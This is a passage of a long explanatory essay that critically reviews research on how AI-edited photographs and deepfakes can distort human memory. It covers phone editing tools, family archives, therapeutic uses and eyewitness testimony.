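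In *Changing History* (Agnoli, 2007), people who saw the altered Beijing photograph gave higher estimates of the number of protesters. Those who saw the altered Rome photograph rated the protest as more violent and more negative, and recalled more physical confrontation, property damage and injuries. They were also less inclined to take part in future protests. The pictures affected both younger and older adults.

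It is hard to say how much of this was memory. Most people know a foreign protest only from the news, and someone with no idea how many people were in Tiananmen Square will sensibly estimate from the photograph in front of them. The MIT experiment is better in this respect because the researchers knew exactly what each participant had seen beforehand. *Changing beliefs about past public events with believable and unbelievable doctored photographs* is explicitly about beliefs, and reports three later studies using invented unrest at the 2012 Olympic torch relay and the 2011 royal wedding.

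The older work shows that, years before generative AI, a person with photo-editing software could change people's accounts of an event. The MIT experiment had no group that saw hand-edited pictures, so it cannot show that AI adds anything to that effect.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also say in the preprint that they believe theirs is the first study of how manipulated videos affect the formation of false memories. As worded, the claim is wrong, because Robert Nash, Kimberley Wade and Stephen Lindsay published experiments with doctored video in 2009. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025), a review of experiments on deepfakes, cites earlier work in which doctored videos distorted people's beliefs about their own past actions.

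*Face/Off* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2023) describes two earlier experiments of this kind. In one, from 2010, Wade and colleagues showed people a doctored video of a fellow participant cheating at a gambling task. These people were three times as likely to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating as people who had only heard that a video existed. Some may have signed because the video seemed to be good evidence, not because they remembered the cheating. In the other experiment, people watched a doctored video of themselves cheating and became more likely to believe they had done it.

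The preprint cites research on deepfakes and false memories of politics, which is hard to reconcile with the claim to be first. It may well be true, more narrowly, that no earlier team had used AI to turn edited photographs into clips and then tested people's memory of the photographs.

### Whether a sentence would have done the same

The MIT experiment also had no group that read a false description. The University College Cork team behind *Face/Off* has made that comparison several times, using fabricated events instead of altered details.

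In *Face/Off*, Murphy and colleagues told people about film remakes that don't exist, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. Each of the 436 people in the final sample read about six films, four real and two invented. They also watched clips for three of the six, and any clip for an invented film was a deepfake. The researchers had excluded 111 people who said they hadn't watched the clips, and a few others.

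On average, 49% of participants had a false memory of an invented remake. Adding a deepfake to the description made no significant difference for any of the four films:

| Invented remake | False memories after text | False memories after text and deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| *The Shining* | 39% | 40% |
| *Captain Marvel* | 70% | 75% |
| *The Matrix* | 45% | 39% |
| *Indiana Jones* | 44% | 42% |

The 49% figure has a worse scoring problem than the MIT figure. It includes people who said they had seen the remake or clips from it, but also people who had "never seen this film" and had only heard of it. Vaguely feeling that you have heard about a film is very different from remembering it. When the researchers later revealed that some of the films might be fake, participants on average rated the invented ones at about 30 on a scale from 0 (definitely not real) to 100 (definitely real), compared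 with 66 for the real ones. The comparison between text and video is more reliable than the total, because the researchers scored both the same way.

Murphy and Flynn's earlier paper, *Deepfake false memories* (2021), had a similar result. Across two experiments, 682 people saw fake news stories as text, text with a photograph, or text with a deepfake, and the deepfakes did not consistently produce more false memories. In one version of the balloon-ride experiment, 80% of people who read text formed a false memory, compared with 50% of those who saw a doctored photograph. Murphy and colleagues suggest that a picture leaves people with less to imagine, and so with fewer images of their own to mistake for a memory later.

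In *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) asked a first-year undergraduate to make deepfakes of Irish politicians with easily available tools, then tested the invented scandals on 443 people. They conclude that the deepfakes planted false memories but were not consistently more effective than simple text.

In *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, however, Hedrih (2025) reports rates that differ by format. Only 6% of people falsely remembered the scandal after reading about it, compared with 14% after an audio or video deepfake and 25% after a deepfake the student made with a paid service. The paid version targeted a single politician, so the story may account for some of the difference. Still, the study doesn't rule out an effect of format, especially now that video tools have improved. In a larger Cork study covered by The Journal, an Irish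 news site, more than 2,000 participants were almost as likely to form a false memory from text as from a deepfake video.

It is uncertain how far this applies to a bride's smile. *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?*, a systematic review, notes that different kinds of false memory, such as remembering an invented event and misremembering a detail of a real one, are only very weakly correlated, which suggests that they have different causes. An edited photograph is also much easier to confuse with its original than a sentence is. A cheap experiment could test whether a sentence such as "the bride smiled throughout the ceremony" would mislead as many people as the edited picture did, or far fewer.

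### The case for studying AI edits anyway

Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that AI makes alterations cheap, common and easy to overlook. Their argument doesn't depend on AI edits being more powerful than older methods. They distinguish AI edits from deepfakes, which typically show something entirely fabricated and may put viewers on their guard. People may be less alert to a small change in a picture of their own life. Phones can make some changes automatically, and a friend or relative may improve a picture before sharing it without saying what they changed.

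This is a sensible reason to study the subject. An effect no stronger than a retouched print's would matter more if it reached millions of people who didn't know about the retouching. But the argument rests on how people use their phones, and the experiment adds no evidence for it. Participants knew they were looking at "enhanced" pictures, though not what had changed, and they had not taken the originals. The researchers call for a follow-up on whether it matters who makes the edit. They expect that people may eventually forget their own edits, which is plausible but untested.

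The researchers also concede that 24 images may not represent AI-generated content well, that all the participants lived in the United States, and that a controlled experiment may not reflect how people come across altered pictures in daily life. Participants saw the altered pictures once, briefly, and answered questions immediately afterward. The team did not retest them a week or a year later, or examine whether the errors would persist after a correction.

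Pataranutaporn and colleagues expect that longer or repeated exposure would strengthen the effect, and they point out that implanting a false memory often involves gradual, repeated suggestion. Only a delayed test could show how long the errors would last. Ching and colleagues raise the possibility of a "sleeper effect", in which people remember a message after forgetting the reason to doubt it. Somebody might remember the smile long after forgetting that the picture was an enhanced copy. But a person who sees 24 pictures of strangers once, on a screen, may forget the smile within days along with everything else.

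Research on deepfakes has the same gap. Ching and colleagues found 22 relevant studies published up to April 2024. Only two measured memory, none included a long-term follow-up, and most had no comparison with text or another older format. The MIT preprint, which appeared after their search ended, also lacks a long-term follow-up and such a comparison.

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of the photo experiment. The project page for MIT Media Lab's *AI-Implanted False Memories* lists another paper by the team, but that paper is one of the companion chatbot studies. An independent team could repeat the photo experiment with the same number of people, add the missing groups, and use pictures from current editing tools. Until one does, the estimated size of the effect comes from a single sample of 200 people and 12 altered pictures.

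## AI photo editing on phones

Participants in the MIT experiment saw photographs they had not taken, with changes chosen by the researchers, whereas phone owners usually took the picture themselves and often asked for the change. How far the finding applies to phone owners depends partly on what phones do to photographs, which varies greatly between features.

### What counts as an edit

A phone processes every photograph it takes. It typically merges several exposures, reduces noise and adjusts color before saving the image, so almost every phone picture is edited in the loosest sense. Routine corrections such as noise reduction raise little concern about false memories.

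Camera software makes capture-time edits while taking a picture, and later edits change a photograph that is already saved. If "the original" means the earliest saved version, it may already include capture-time edits, with no earlier picture for comparison.

Edits also differ in whether the user chose them for that particular photo. Tapping on a stranger to remove him is a choice about one photo, but a camera setting switched on in March can still edit a group photo taken in August, when the user may have forgotten the setting exists.

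For memory, the most important distinction is between appearance edits, which change a picture's brightness, color or sharpness, and content edits, which change the people, objects, expressions or surroundings it shows. A rough test for a content edit is whether it would change the answer to a question like "Was anyone standing by the door?"

Some edits are hard to classify because they can improve a photo and also change what it shows. Google's Pro Res Zoom, introduced on the Pixel 10 Pro phones, adds detail to distant subjects using a diffusion model, a type of AI that generates images. It is meant to sharpen the picture, but if the camera barely recorded the letters on a sign, the generated letters may be wrong. Changes to lighting can also be hard to classify. The MIT researchers counted a changed time of day as an edit to the environment, and brightening a dusk photograph enough makes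 much the same change.

### What phones offer in late 2026

Google, Apple and Samsung all offer object removal. Apple introduced its tool, Clean Up, in iOS 18 and made it much stronger in iOS 27, the iPhone software for autumn 2026. According to MacRumors' *What's New in the iOS 27 Photos App*, the old version worked best on small items in simple surroundings, while the new one can reconstruct more of the background. Engadget's *How to use the AI Clean Up tool in iOS 27* recommends it for removing photobombers. Samsung's Generative edit also lets users move and resize objects. In Google Photos, users can tap or circle part of a picture and get suggestions, such as erasing a distraction.

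Combined group shots are mainly a Google feature. Best Take blends similar photographs so that nobody is blinking or looking away, and the user can pick each person's expression. On the Pixel 10, Auto Best Take does this automatically. According to Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10*, the feature activates when the phone detects a group photo, analyzes up to 150 frames over several seconds, and blends a picture when no single frame is good enough. On its help page, however, Google tells owners to turn on two camera settings first. Add Me puts the photographer in the group. One person takes a picture, then trades places with somebody in it, who takes a second, and Google's software blends the two.

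These features combine things the camera recorded. But according to gen-ai.news, Adobe added a tool to its Lightroom phone app in October 2026 that generates open eyes for someone who blinked instead of taking them from another frame.

The Pixel 11, released in August 2026, also has Magic Capture, which chooses good moments from a burst. Google's *Stay present while taking pictures with Magic Capture on Pixel 11* (2026) puts a typical session at almost 400 frames. Choosing a frame is not an edit, and the phone crops, straightens or unblurs the results only if the owner opts in. PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) lists "less in-your-face" generative AI among the phone's strengths. That could mean the phone makes fewer edits or that owners just notice them less, which would be worse for memory.

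Several phone tools can add objects or surroundings to a photograph. Samsung's *How to Use Photo Assist*, a guide for the Galaxy S26, advertises adding elements and changing backgrounds with a few simple words. An older Samsung tool turns a rough drawing into a realistic object, such as a puppy on an empty chair. Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) announced Spatial Reframing, which lets the user change a photograph's composition by dragging the picture as if moving the camera. The software generates whatever the camera did not capture. Apple's Extend tool adds space around a photograph's edges, and Samsung's *How to use Generative photo editing with Galaxy AI* describes a similar tool that also completes partly visible objects.

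Google has increased its AI-assisted zoom from 100x on the Pixel 10 Pro to 120x on the Pixel 11 Pro. Android Authority notes that the ordinary Pixel 11 lacks the feature and suggests that a weaker version would suit people "who don't mind generative imagery".

Users can also edit a photo by describing the change aloud or in writing. Google first offered this on the Pixel 10 and began extending it to all eligible Android users in the United States in September 2025 (Google, 2025). Google suggests that users can say "make it better", request a straighter picture, better shadows and greener grass all at once, or put their dog on the Moon.

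Google Photos can also turn still pictures into videos. Feedbagel, a news aggregator, lists an update that lets users describe in words the video they want. Editing a photograph and then animating it produces the kind of clip that misled the most people in the MIT experiment.

| Feature | When | Chosen or automatic | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and color correction | Capture or later | Either | Appearance |
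| AI-assisted zoom | Capture | User zooms, software adds detail | Appearance, sometimes content |
| Auto Best Take | Capture or just after | Automatic once switched on | Content: expressions |
| Add Me | Capture | Chosen | Content: who stands together |
| Object removal | Later | Chosen | Content |
| Extend, Spatial Reframing | Later | Chosen | Content, mainly background |
| Editing by request | Later | Chosen, details left to software | Either |
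| Still to video | Later | Chosen | Content: invented movement |

There seem to be no reliable public figures on how many people use these tools or how many of their photographs they alter. Availability is a poor substitute for those figures, because it varies by phone and country, and people who have the tools may never open them. Apple's new tools, for example, need at least an iPhone 15 Pro, and when Apple announced them it said they would not be available in China for the time being.

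### From the experiment to a phone

Pataranutaporn and colleagues present their experiment as a simulation of how people come across AI-edited pictures in everyday life. To apply the result to somebody's phone, four things have to be true:

1. The person later looks at the edited version.
2. The edit changed a detail that the person will need to remember.
3. The person never noticed the edit or has forgotten it.
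4. Seeing the edited version changes what the person remembers.

People probably look at edited versions more than at originals, because they edit photos to have a better picture to look at. They also send the edited version to relatives. According to Samsung's *Photo Assist* page, edited pictures are saved as copies, and iPhone Life's *How to Extend a Photo on Your iPhone with iOS 27* shows that one tap restores the original after an extension, but most people have little reason to go back to it. Many phone photos are never opened again, though, so they can't mislead their owners.

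Most phone edits probably don't change a detail that matters. The MIT researchers chose edits for "shifting the original context and meaning of the images" and then asked about those details. A parent who removes a trash can from a birthday picture changes its content, but nobody will ask about the trash can. Few people would add a military vehicle to a vacation photo or change a runner's ethnicity. Even in the experiment, adding or removing objects in still photographs led to few additional errors.

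Changed expressions are a more serious concern. Among the stills, edits to people had the largest effect, and phones change faces when they combine group shots. The phone takes the replacement face from a frame shot moments earlier or later, so a bride who smiles in a combined picture did smile at about that time. The MIT researchers' edit of a bride's face had no such connection to what happened.

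The claim that people fail to notice or remember their own edits is the easiest to doubt. Anyone who circles a stranger to erase him has to look at him first, possibly for longer than they did at the event. Apple's app also shows a preview that blurs the areas it will generate before the user commits to the change, according to PetaPixel's *Apple’s Photos App is Getting Three New AI-Powered Editing Tools* (2026). Both steps might even help people remember what they removed.

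A vague request gives much less protection than a specific one. Someone who says "make it better" and likes the result may never work out what changed. Neither may someone who picks one of the finished versions offered by Google's AI Enhance. These users are in roughly the same position as the MIT participants, who knew that the pictures were "enhanced" but not how. Relatives who receive the picture may not know that it was edited at all.

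The MIT team expects people to eventually forget their own edits, and researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They could ask one group to remove something from their own recent photographs, have friends do the editing for a second group, and question both groups six months later. If the people who did their own editing made far fewer errors, most of the worry about edits people choose to make would disappear, and concern could shift to shared pictures and automatic features.

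The experiment supports the claim that an edited picture can change people's answers about the original. But its participants had seen the bride for about five seconds, and a guest who spent nine hours at the wedding has far more to compare the picture with. Personal experience doesn't fully protect people, since earlier researchers used fake childhood photographs and doctored videos to distort people's memories of their own lives. A phone owner may also see an edited picture dozens of times over many years, while the participants saw theirs once. Longer experience of the event may weaken the effect and repeated viewing may strengthen it, but nobody has measured the combined result.

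The other conditions matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a phone holds 1,000 photographs and its owner has edited 200 of them with AI. In 20 of those, the edit changed a detail that could matter, and for 10 of the 20, the owner keeps looking at the new version and has forgotten the edit. In the experiment, edited stills produced 12.5 more wrong answers per 100 questions than unedited ones. At that rate, asking the owner one question about each of the 10 pictures would produce about one additional wrong answer.

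Even one error per phone would add up to a very large number across all phone owners, and it would matter a great deal to the few people whose error was about something important. The experiment's percentages apply only to the last 10 photographs in the example, and no one knows whether 10 is realistic.

### The missing bystanders

Pataranutaporn and colleagues give a crime-scene example in which an automatic filter removes the bystanders, and they call this filter "a feature already available in Google Photos and other camera apps". None of the Google features described above works that way. Google's removal tools remove things only when the user asks, and Auto Best Take replaces expressions but leaves people where they are. Another app may do what the researchers describe, but the claim appears to be wrong about Google Photos.

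In a more realistic case, a woman photographs her daughter at a street fair and later chooses to remove three men from the background. The next day she learns that somebody robbed the stall behind them, and the police ask who was nearby. She will probably remember removing some people, because she did it only the day before, and she can check whether the phone still has the original. After a year she might have forgotten the men entirely, although she might well have forgotten them even if she hadn't edited the photo.

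Her husband was also at the fair, and she sent him the picture without mentioning the edit, so he resembles the MIT participants more closely than she does. If he vaguely remembers some men near the stall, he may look at the empty sidewalk in the photograph and decide he was mistaken. The experiment can't show how large this risk is. None of the nine edits the researchers describe removed a whole person, and they don't report separate results for removals and additions.

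Suppose a filter had removed the men automatically and the woman had never noticed them. She has no memory of the men for the picture to distort, and she can truthfully tell the police, "I didn't see anyone." But after seeing the edited picture, she may be tempted to say, "There was no one there," a stronger claim that is false. The greater loss is that an unedited photo would have shown the police the men she missed.

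If the phone had only brightened the picture, the men would still be in it and might even be easier to recognize. But if someone asked the woman how dark it was, she could still get it wrong, because a picture that looks like early evening might mislead her about a scene that was nearly black. Her answer could matter, since how well a witness can see a face depends on the light.

If a phone blends several frames into a group shot of five friends, the picture is a good guide to who was there but not to what they were doing at one instant. One friend might have turned toward the stall just as the robbery began, and the software might have replaced that face with an earlier smile. Add Me can cause a different mistake because it shows two people side by side when one of them was holding the phone.

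### The makers' reply

Phone makers and photographers have a good point against much of this, which is that photographs have never been neutral records. The photographer chooses the moment, tells everybody to smile, and steps to the left to keep a stranger out of the frame. Newspapers and portrait studios retouched pictures long before computers. If stepping to the left is acceptable, it isn't obvious why removing the stranger afterward is worse, since the two pictures may be almost identical.

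Slashdot's *Apple and Google Diverge on Photography Philosophy* quotes a Google executive who took the argument further in August 2024, saying that some AI edits produce a moment that is "authentic to your memory and to the greater context", even if it isn't faithful to a particular millisecond. The point has merit for group photos. If a guest blinked as the shutter opened but had her eyes open for nearly the whole evening, an edited photo with her eyes open gives a better idea of the evening than the original.

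The MIT experiment provides little evidence against that because it tested memory of photographs, not of events. If the researchers had asked whether the guest's eyes were open in the original picture, a "yes" would have counted as a false memory, even though it would correctly describe the party. The participants had only the photograph to remember, but people who look at their own pictures usually remember the event too.

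The experiment also did not compare editing with selective framing, so it can't show that removing a stranger from a picture does more harm than framing the shot to leave him out. Removal might do more harm because the edited picture shows an empty sidewalk where he stood, which contradicts what a witness saw, while a tightly framed picture doesn't show that spot. The difference may matter little in practice if people don't think about what lies outside the frame.

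The experiment raises a problem for Google's defense that edits match the way people remember things. An edit may match the owner's memory on the day it is made. But if looking at the edited picture gradually changes that memory, the two will match years later even if they didn't at first, and the owner's feeling that the picture is faithful will no longer be evidence that it is. The defense also covers some edits much better than others. Nobody will come to believe that their dog went to the Moon, but clouds added to a clear sky are much easier to believe, and they may not match anyone's memory.

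Some people may want their memories to change. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that a brighter picture of a gloomy day could be comforting, and that therapists might one day use edited pictures to make traumatic memories less distressing. They add that such therapy would need professional supervision and the person's informed consent. Someone who knowingly brightens a photo of a sad vacation has agreed to the edit, but perhaps not to remembering the vacation differently.

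Apple's public position is stricter than Google's. In 2024, its head of camera software, Jon McCormack, responded to Google by calling a photograph a celebration of something that "really, actually happened", as Digital Camera World reported in *Mark my words*. Apple has since added its own generative tools but limited what they can do, and McCormack defended those limits in a June 2026 interview, *Apple’s Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*. Clean Up can't remove the main subject, the tools don't alter the main subject's face, and Extend can enlarge a photograph only once, by 25%.

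McCormack didn't present these limits as a response to memory research, but the limit on faces rules out the kind of edit that misled the most people in the experiment's still photographs. The limits don't cover the men at the street fair, because Apple's tools can change the background, where bystanders usually are.

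## Personal photo archives as records and reminders

A saved photograph records what was in front of the camera and helps people recall the occasion. An edit can make it better for one of these purposes and worse for the other.

Suppose a family photographs a grandmother at her eightieth birthday party, in poor light, with a walking frame beside her chair. Her grandson brightens the picture and removes the walking frame. The family hangs the edited version in the hall and tells visitors stories about the party, whereas the dim original would probably have stayed on a phone. Three years later, a doctor asks when the grandmother began having trouble walking. Her daughter remembers the picture and says it must have been after the party. The edit made the picture a better reminder of the day, but removed the record that the grandmother already had a walking frame.

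The MIT participants looked at pictures of strangers, so their answers are weak evidence of how a daughter would remember a party she attended. The closest evidence on people's own lives comes from implantation studies, in which researchers try to get adults to remember a childhood event that never happened.

### The balloon ride

The best-known study of implanting false memories with a photograph dates from 2002, and the fake childhood pictures that the MIT team cites come from it. Kimberley Wade and three colleagues ran it in Wellington, New Zealand. Fstoppers' *How a Doctored Photo Created False Memories* (2026) describes it in detail. A relative of each of the 20 students secretly supplied family photographs and confirmed that the student had never been up in a hot-air balloon. The researchers pasted the student as a child, along with at least one family member, into a picture of a balloon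 basket. They then put the fake picture in a booklet with three genuine childhood photographs.

Wade interviewed each student three times over one to two weeks. At first, nearly all of them remembered nothing about the balloon ride. Wade told them this was common with events people hadn't thought about for years. She asked them to close their eyes and picture themselves in the basket, including who was with them, the weather and the view over the side. The students took the booklet home and spent a few minutes each night trying to remember.

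By the third interview, four of the 20 students had clear false memories and six had partial ones. Students with clear false memories said they remembered the ride and consistently added details that weren't in the picture. Those with partial ones added feelings or companions but did not claim to remember the flight itself. On average, students with clear false memories were 67% confident that the ride had happened, and those with partial ones were 25% confident. Students averaged 91% for real events that they remembered. The widely quoted figure of 50% therefore includes several people who mostly doubted the ride. Because the sample was so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 27% and 73%.

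Everyone saw the fake picture, and everyone who struggled to remember the ride also did the imagery exercise, so the experiment cannot show how much the photograph contributed by itself. But no student remembered the ride on first seeing the picture. Seven had at least a partial memory by the end of the first interview, after the exercise. Ten others remembered nothing in that interview, and none of them developed a false memory later, even after a week or more with the photograph.

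The researchers also split the students' accounts into clauses and found that, on average, fewer than 30% contained details that could have come from the picture. The rest came from the imagery exercise, imagination and real experiences. The researchers measured what the accounts contained, not what caused them, so the figure doesn't support Fstoppers' summary that the doctored image accounted for less than a third of the false memories. A picture can supply few of the details and still be the reason a student thinks there is something to remember. In the first interview, students often said the ride must have happened because there was a photograph of it.

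According to Fstoppers, a Norwegian team repeated the procedure two decades later with a ride on a Viking ship, which was more plausible for Norwegians. Eight of the 20 participants (40%) reported partial or clear false beliefs or memories. This suggests the original result wasn't a fluke of one laboratory, but the sample was just as small, and the eight include people who believed they had taken the ride but didn't remember it.

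### A short description can work as well

In 2005, Garry and Wade gave some people a fake photograph of the balloon ride and others a 45-word description of it. More people reported false memories after reading the description. In *Anchoring effects in the development of false childhood memories*, Wade, Garry and colleagues then gave 53 people both, in different orders. Those who read the description first were more likely to develop false images or memories than those who saw the photograph first. Like the Cork team, the researchers think a description leaves more to the imagination.

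The advantage of text is uncertain, though. In the first interview, when each person had seen only one version, descriptions did not produce more false reports than photographs, contrary to the 2005 result. No one in either group reported anything false until the guided imagery began. The photograph alone wasn't enough in the original experiment either.

In *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) scored 423 people's accounts by a single set of criteria. They found false memories in 25.9% of people who saw a photograph of the invented event and 33.6% of those who did not. Every such photograph showed a balloon ride, so the gap may have more to do with that event than with the use of photographs. The difference was much larger between people who were encouraged to imagine the event (37.3%) and those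 who were not (19.0%), although here too the studies differed in other ways.

These results agree with the Cork experiments on invented films, in which adding a video to a written description made little difference. They also suggest that someone worried about a family album should pay attention to the captions and the stories relatives tell while looking at it, as well as to edits to the photos.

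### When the photograph is genuine

An accurate photograph can also be a misleading reminder. In *True Photographs and False Memories*, Lindsay, Hagen and colleagues (2004) asked 45 undergraduates to remember three events from their school days. The students' parents had supplied two, and the researchers had made up the third, in which the student put Slime, a brightly colored toy goo, in a teacher's desk. About half of the students also received their class photograph from the year of each event. The photographs were unaltered and showed none of the events.

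After a week of trying to remember, 65.2% of the students with class photographs appeared to remember the prank, compared with 22.7% of those without. When told that it had never happened, one student said, "No way! I remember it! That is so weird!" But 42 of the 45 students had correctly picked the prank when asked which event was false. Lindsay and colleagues think many worked it out because most of the experiment had been about that event, though some may have had doubts all along.

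The photographs had much less effect on real memories. Students who had them rated their memories of the two true events only slightly higher, and the difference was not significant. This was a weak test, since the ratings came from a single session and the students rated how vivid and certain their memories felt rather than answering questions with known answers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that looking through old pictures mainly brings back true memories.

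Lindsay and colleagues suggest that the class photograph made the story seem more credible and gave students details to speculate about, such as which classmate might have helped with the prank. This may also explain why *When Photographs Create False Memories*, a review of this research, reports that photographs sometimes increase and sometimes decrease false memories. A photograph of the event itself limits what people can imagine, whereas one of the setting gives them faces and a room to use in imagining what happened.

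Photographs can also affect memory when nobody is telling a false story. Wilma Koutstaal and colleagues reported in 1999 that looking through pictures of some events could help people recall those events but make them worse at recalling others. Taking pictures can affect memory too. In 2014, Linda Henkel found that people on a museum tour remembered fewer of the objects they had photographed than of those they had only looked at, unless they zoomed in on a detail. Alixandra Barasch and colleagues found in 2017 that people who chose what to photograph remembered more of what they saw and less of what they heard. So a photographer may remember an event differently from others who were there, even before anyone edits the photos.

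### Remembering an event or only believing in it

Skeptics argue that implantation studies exaggerate how easily people acquire false memories. In *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, Brewin and Andrews (2016) distinguish believing that an event happened from seeming to recall it and from being confident that the recollection is accurate. They conclude that 47% of participants in these studies had some experience of recalling the invented event, but only 15% had what would probably count as a full memory.

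Scoboria and colleagues object that Brewin and Andrews treat this 15% as a general limit, although it is an average over very different procedures. Scoboria's team reports 30.4%, which includes partial memories. Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought* covers a later reanalysis of the 2023 shopping-mall replication that reported the 35% rate. The reanalysis found that no participant had formed a fully false memory, and that many had described real events or expressed strong doubts about the invented details.

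The skeptics are probably right that full, confident memories of invented events are less common than the headline percentages imply. But for family archives, belief may matter as much as memory. Scoboria and colleagues found that another 23% of participants accepted the invented event to some degree without seeming to remember it. The daughter in the birthday example could give the doctor the wrong date just because she believes her mother was walking unaided then, even if she has no vivid memory of it.

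### What this means for archives today

Nobody in these studies used an archive like the ones on current phones. The table separates the nearest evidence from what is still conjecture.

| Case | Nearest evidence | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Album assembled by software | Real class photos made a false story more convincing | Automatic selection or a wrong caption has a similar effect |
| Photo edited by a relative | People misremembered strangers' photos after seeing edited copies | A small edit misleads someone who was there |
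| Animated picture of a dead relative | Clips of unedited photos had no clear effect in the MIT experiment | Animation changes how people remember someone they knew |
| Child who knows an event only from pictures | Adults came to believe in invented childhood events | The child later seems to remember a detail that an edit added |

Software that assembles albums can affect memory without editing any photos. Koutstaal's results suggest that if it shows the same 30 vacation pictures every summer, the family may remember those moments better and the rest of the trip less well. It could also put pictures from two trips to the same beach under one title, so that each photograph is accurate but the album presents the two trips as one. The class-photo experiment is a reason to take this risk seriously, although its participants spent a week trying to remember a story they thought came from their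 parents, while most people swipe through an album in under a minute.

Relatives were altering family pictures long before phones could do it. By 2002, camera shops were assembling family portraits from separate photographs and deleting former spouses from reunion pictures. People tend to trust what relatives tell them, and implantation studies depend on this trust because participants think the account of the invented event comes from their own family. But a relative who was at an event can also contradict an altered picture of it. In the balloon studies, the researchers limited this by asking participants not to discuss the events with their families.

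Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a TikTok trend of using AI to animate photographs of dead relatives. They suggest these clips may blur the line between real and fabricated memories. The software has to invent how a man turned his head or how quickly he smiled. A grandson who last saw the man at the age of five has very little to compare the clip with, unlike a widow with forty years of memories.

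Viewers know that the dead man did not really move for the camera, but knowing this may not protect them from forming false beliefs about him. *Changing beliefs about past public events with believable and unbelievable doctored photographs* reports that obviously fake pictures shifted people's beliefs about public events to a similar extent as believable ones. Whether the same happens with beliefs about a loved one's mannerisms is unknown. The clip may also be an excellent reminder if it gets the family talking about him.

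Brewin and Andrews give the example of people who were too young to remember visiting New York at the age of two, but correctly believe they did because they have seen pictures of the trip. If someone has edited a picture to put their grandfather beside them on the ferry, they will also believe he was there. Some may eventually feel that they remember the ferry, because adults in implantation studies sometimes went from belief to what seemed like recollection. This usually happened with an interviewer urging them to picture the scene.

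### Changing a memory on purpose

The therapy Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest would use a series of images of a distressing event, each slightly less upsetting than the last, perhaps with the worst elements blurred or removed. A patient would work through the series with a therapist and build less painful associations. The researchers compare this to exposure therapy, in which patients gradually face what they fear, and mention post-traumatic stress disorder and phobias as conditions it might treat. They call for professional supervision and strict ethical guidelines, and say the goal would not be to erase or completely falsify memories.

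The researchers also suggest editing a picture of someone giving a speech to improve the speaker's posture or gestures, so that the speaker remembers the speech as more successful and approaches the next one with more confidence. They specify that the person must be fully informed and that the editing must be part of a wider program of therapy or personal development.

The MIT experiment tested neither idea, since it measured wrong answers rather than distress or confidence in public speaking. The researchers present both as uses of false memories, but the therapy might work without them. A patient could become less afraid of a picture while still remembering accurately what happened, as patients in ordinary exposure therapy do. That would be a better aim, and a trial could check for it by testing memory of the event as well as symptoms.

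Much of the worry about false memories also began in therapy. Some therapists and self-help books advised people who suspected childhood abuse but did not remember it to look through family albums for cues. Lindsay and colleagues ran their class-photo experiment partly to test the risk of this advice. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, acknowledged that the Slime prank was very different from what clients recall in therapy, but still considered the result concerning. A therapist who introduced altered pictures would add false details to a setting where even genuine photographs may mislead.

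The most serious objection is that a person may later need the accurate memory. Someone who has spent months looking at softened pictures of a car crash might have to tell an insurer how fast the other car was going, or a doctor how hard she hit her head. When she consents to using the pictures to feel better, she can't know which details she will need. Keeping the unaltered photographs would preserve the record but might not restore her memory, and they never showed the car's speed. The problem is milder for the speaker, who may see no reason to practice if he remembers a hesitant talk as a confident one.

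It may be possible to undo some of the damage. *Unringing the bell* reports a successful debriefing after an implantation study and describes a method that Oeberst and colleagues evaluated for reversing implanted childhood memories. They reminded participants that a memory can come from a photograph or a relative's description, and explained how people reconstruct the past. But the researchers knew which events they had invented, and they intervened at the end of the third interview. A patient who wants her original memory back ten years later may have no one to tell her which parts came from the pictures.

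## Eyewitness testimony after seeing altered images

A witness who misremembers a scene after looking at an altered photograph is sincere when he gives a false account. He has no motive to deceive that a lawyer could expose, as a lying witness might. He also doesn't commit perjury, which requires a person to say something he doesn't believe. Psychologists would call his memory contaminated, meaning that information he encountered after the event has changed what he remembers or reports, whether or not anyone intended it.

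He may also remember the scene correctly but tell the police what the photograph shows, because he trusts it more than his memory. His statement will be just as wrong, although careful questioning might still bring out what he remembers.

### From the phone to the witness stand

The husband at the street fair received a picture from which his wife had erased three men. For that picture to affect a trial, he must have noticed the men, looked at the picture before talking to the police, and come to remember the sidewalk as empty. An officer then has to ask about that part of the street, and the husband has to answer "There was no one there" rather than "I don't remember." His answer goes into a written statement, which he will probably reread before testifying a year later. By then he may have looked at the picture many more times. The statement and the picture will agree only because both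 result from the same edit.

The sequence can stop at any point. A lawyer may obtain the original image, someone else may remember the men, or the case may depend on something else. No experiment has followed people through the whole sequence.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also describe how an AI-altered picture that exaggerates the details of a crime or puts a person in a misleading context could spread on social media, where witnesses or jurors would take in the false details. This is plausible, but the researchers overstate their findings when they write that their study has shown how such material could inflate the confidence of a witness who started with little. Participants rated their confidence only once, after seeing the second set of pictures, so the experiment could not measure whether anyone's confidence rose.

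The researchers recommend building AI detection into courtroom presentation tools and police body-camera systems to keep altered media out of evidence. That might stop a lawyer from showing the jury a fake, but it wouldn't help if a witness had seen an altered picture on a phone eight months earlier and their testimony now reflected it.

An altered face could do more damage than a sidewalk edited to look empty. If someone uses an AI tool to sharpen a blurred security camera image, the tool has to invent features the camera did not record. A witness who has studied the result may later look for the invented face in a police lineup. The MIT experiment did not test this, because its participants never had to recognize a suspect.

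### The Steve Titus case

Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite the case of Steve Titus to show how a mistaken memory can lead to a conviction. A jury in Washington State wrongly convicted him of a rape committed in 1980. The case involved no AI and no altered photograph. The victim picked Titus from a set of police photographs, but with low confidence. Loftus said in a 2013 talk that the victim had called his picture "the closest" but was "absolutely positive" at the trial.

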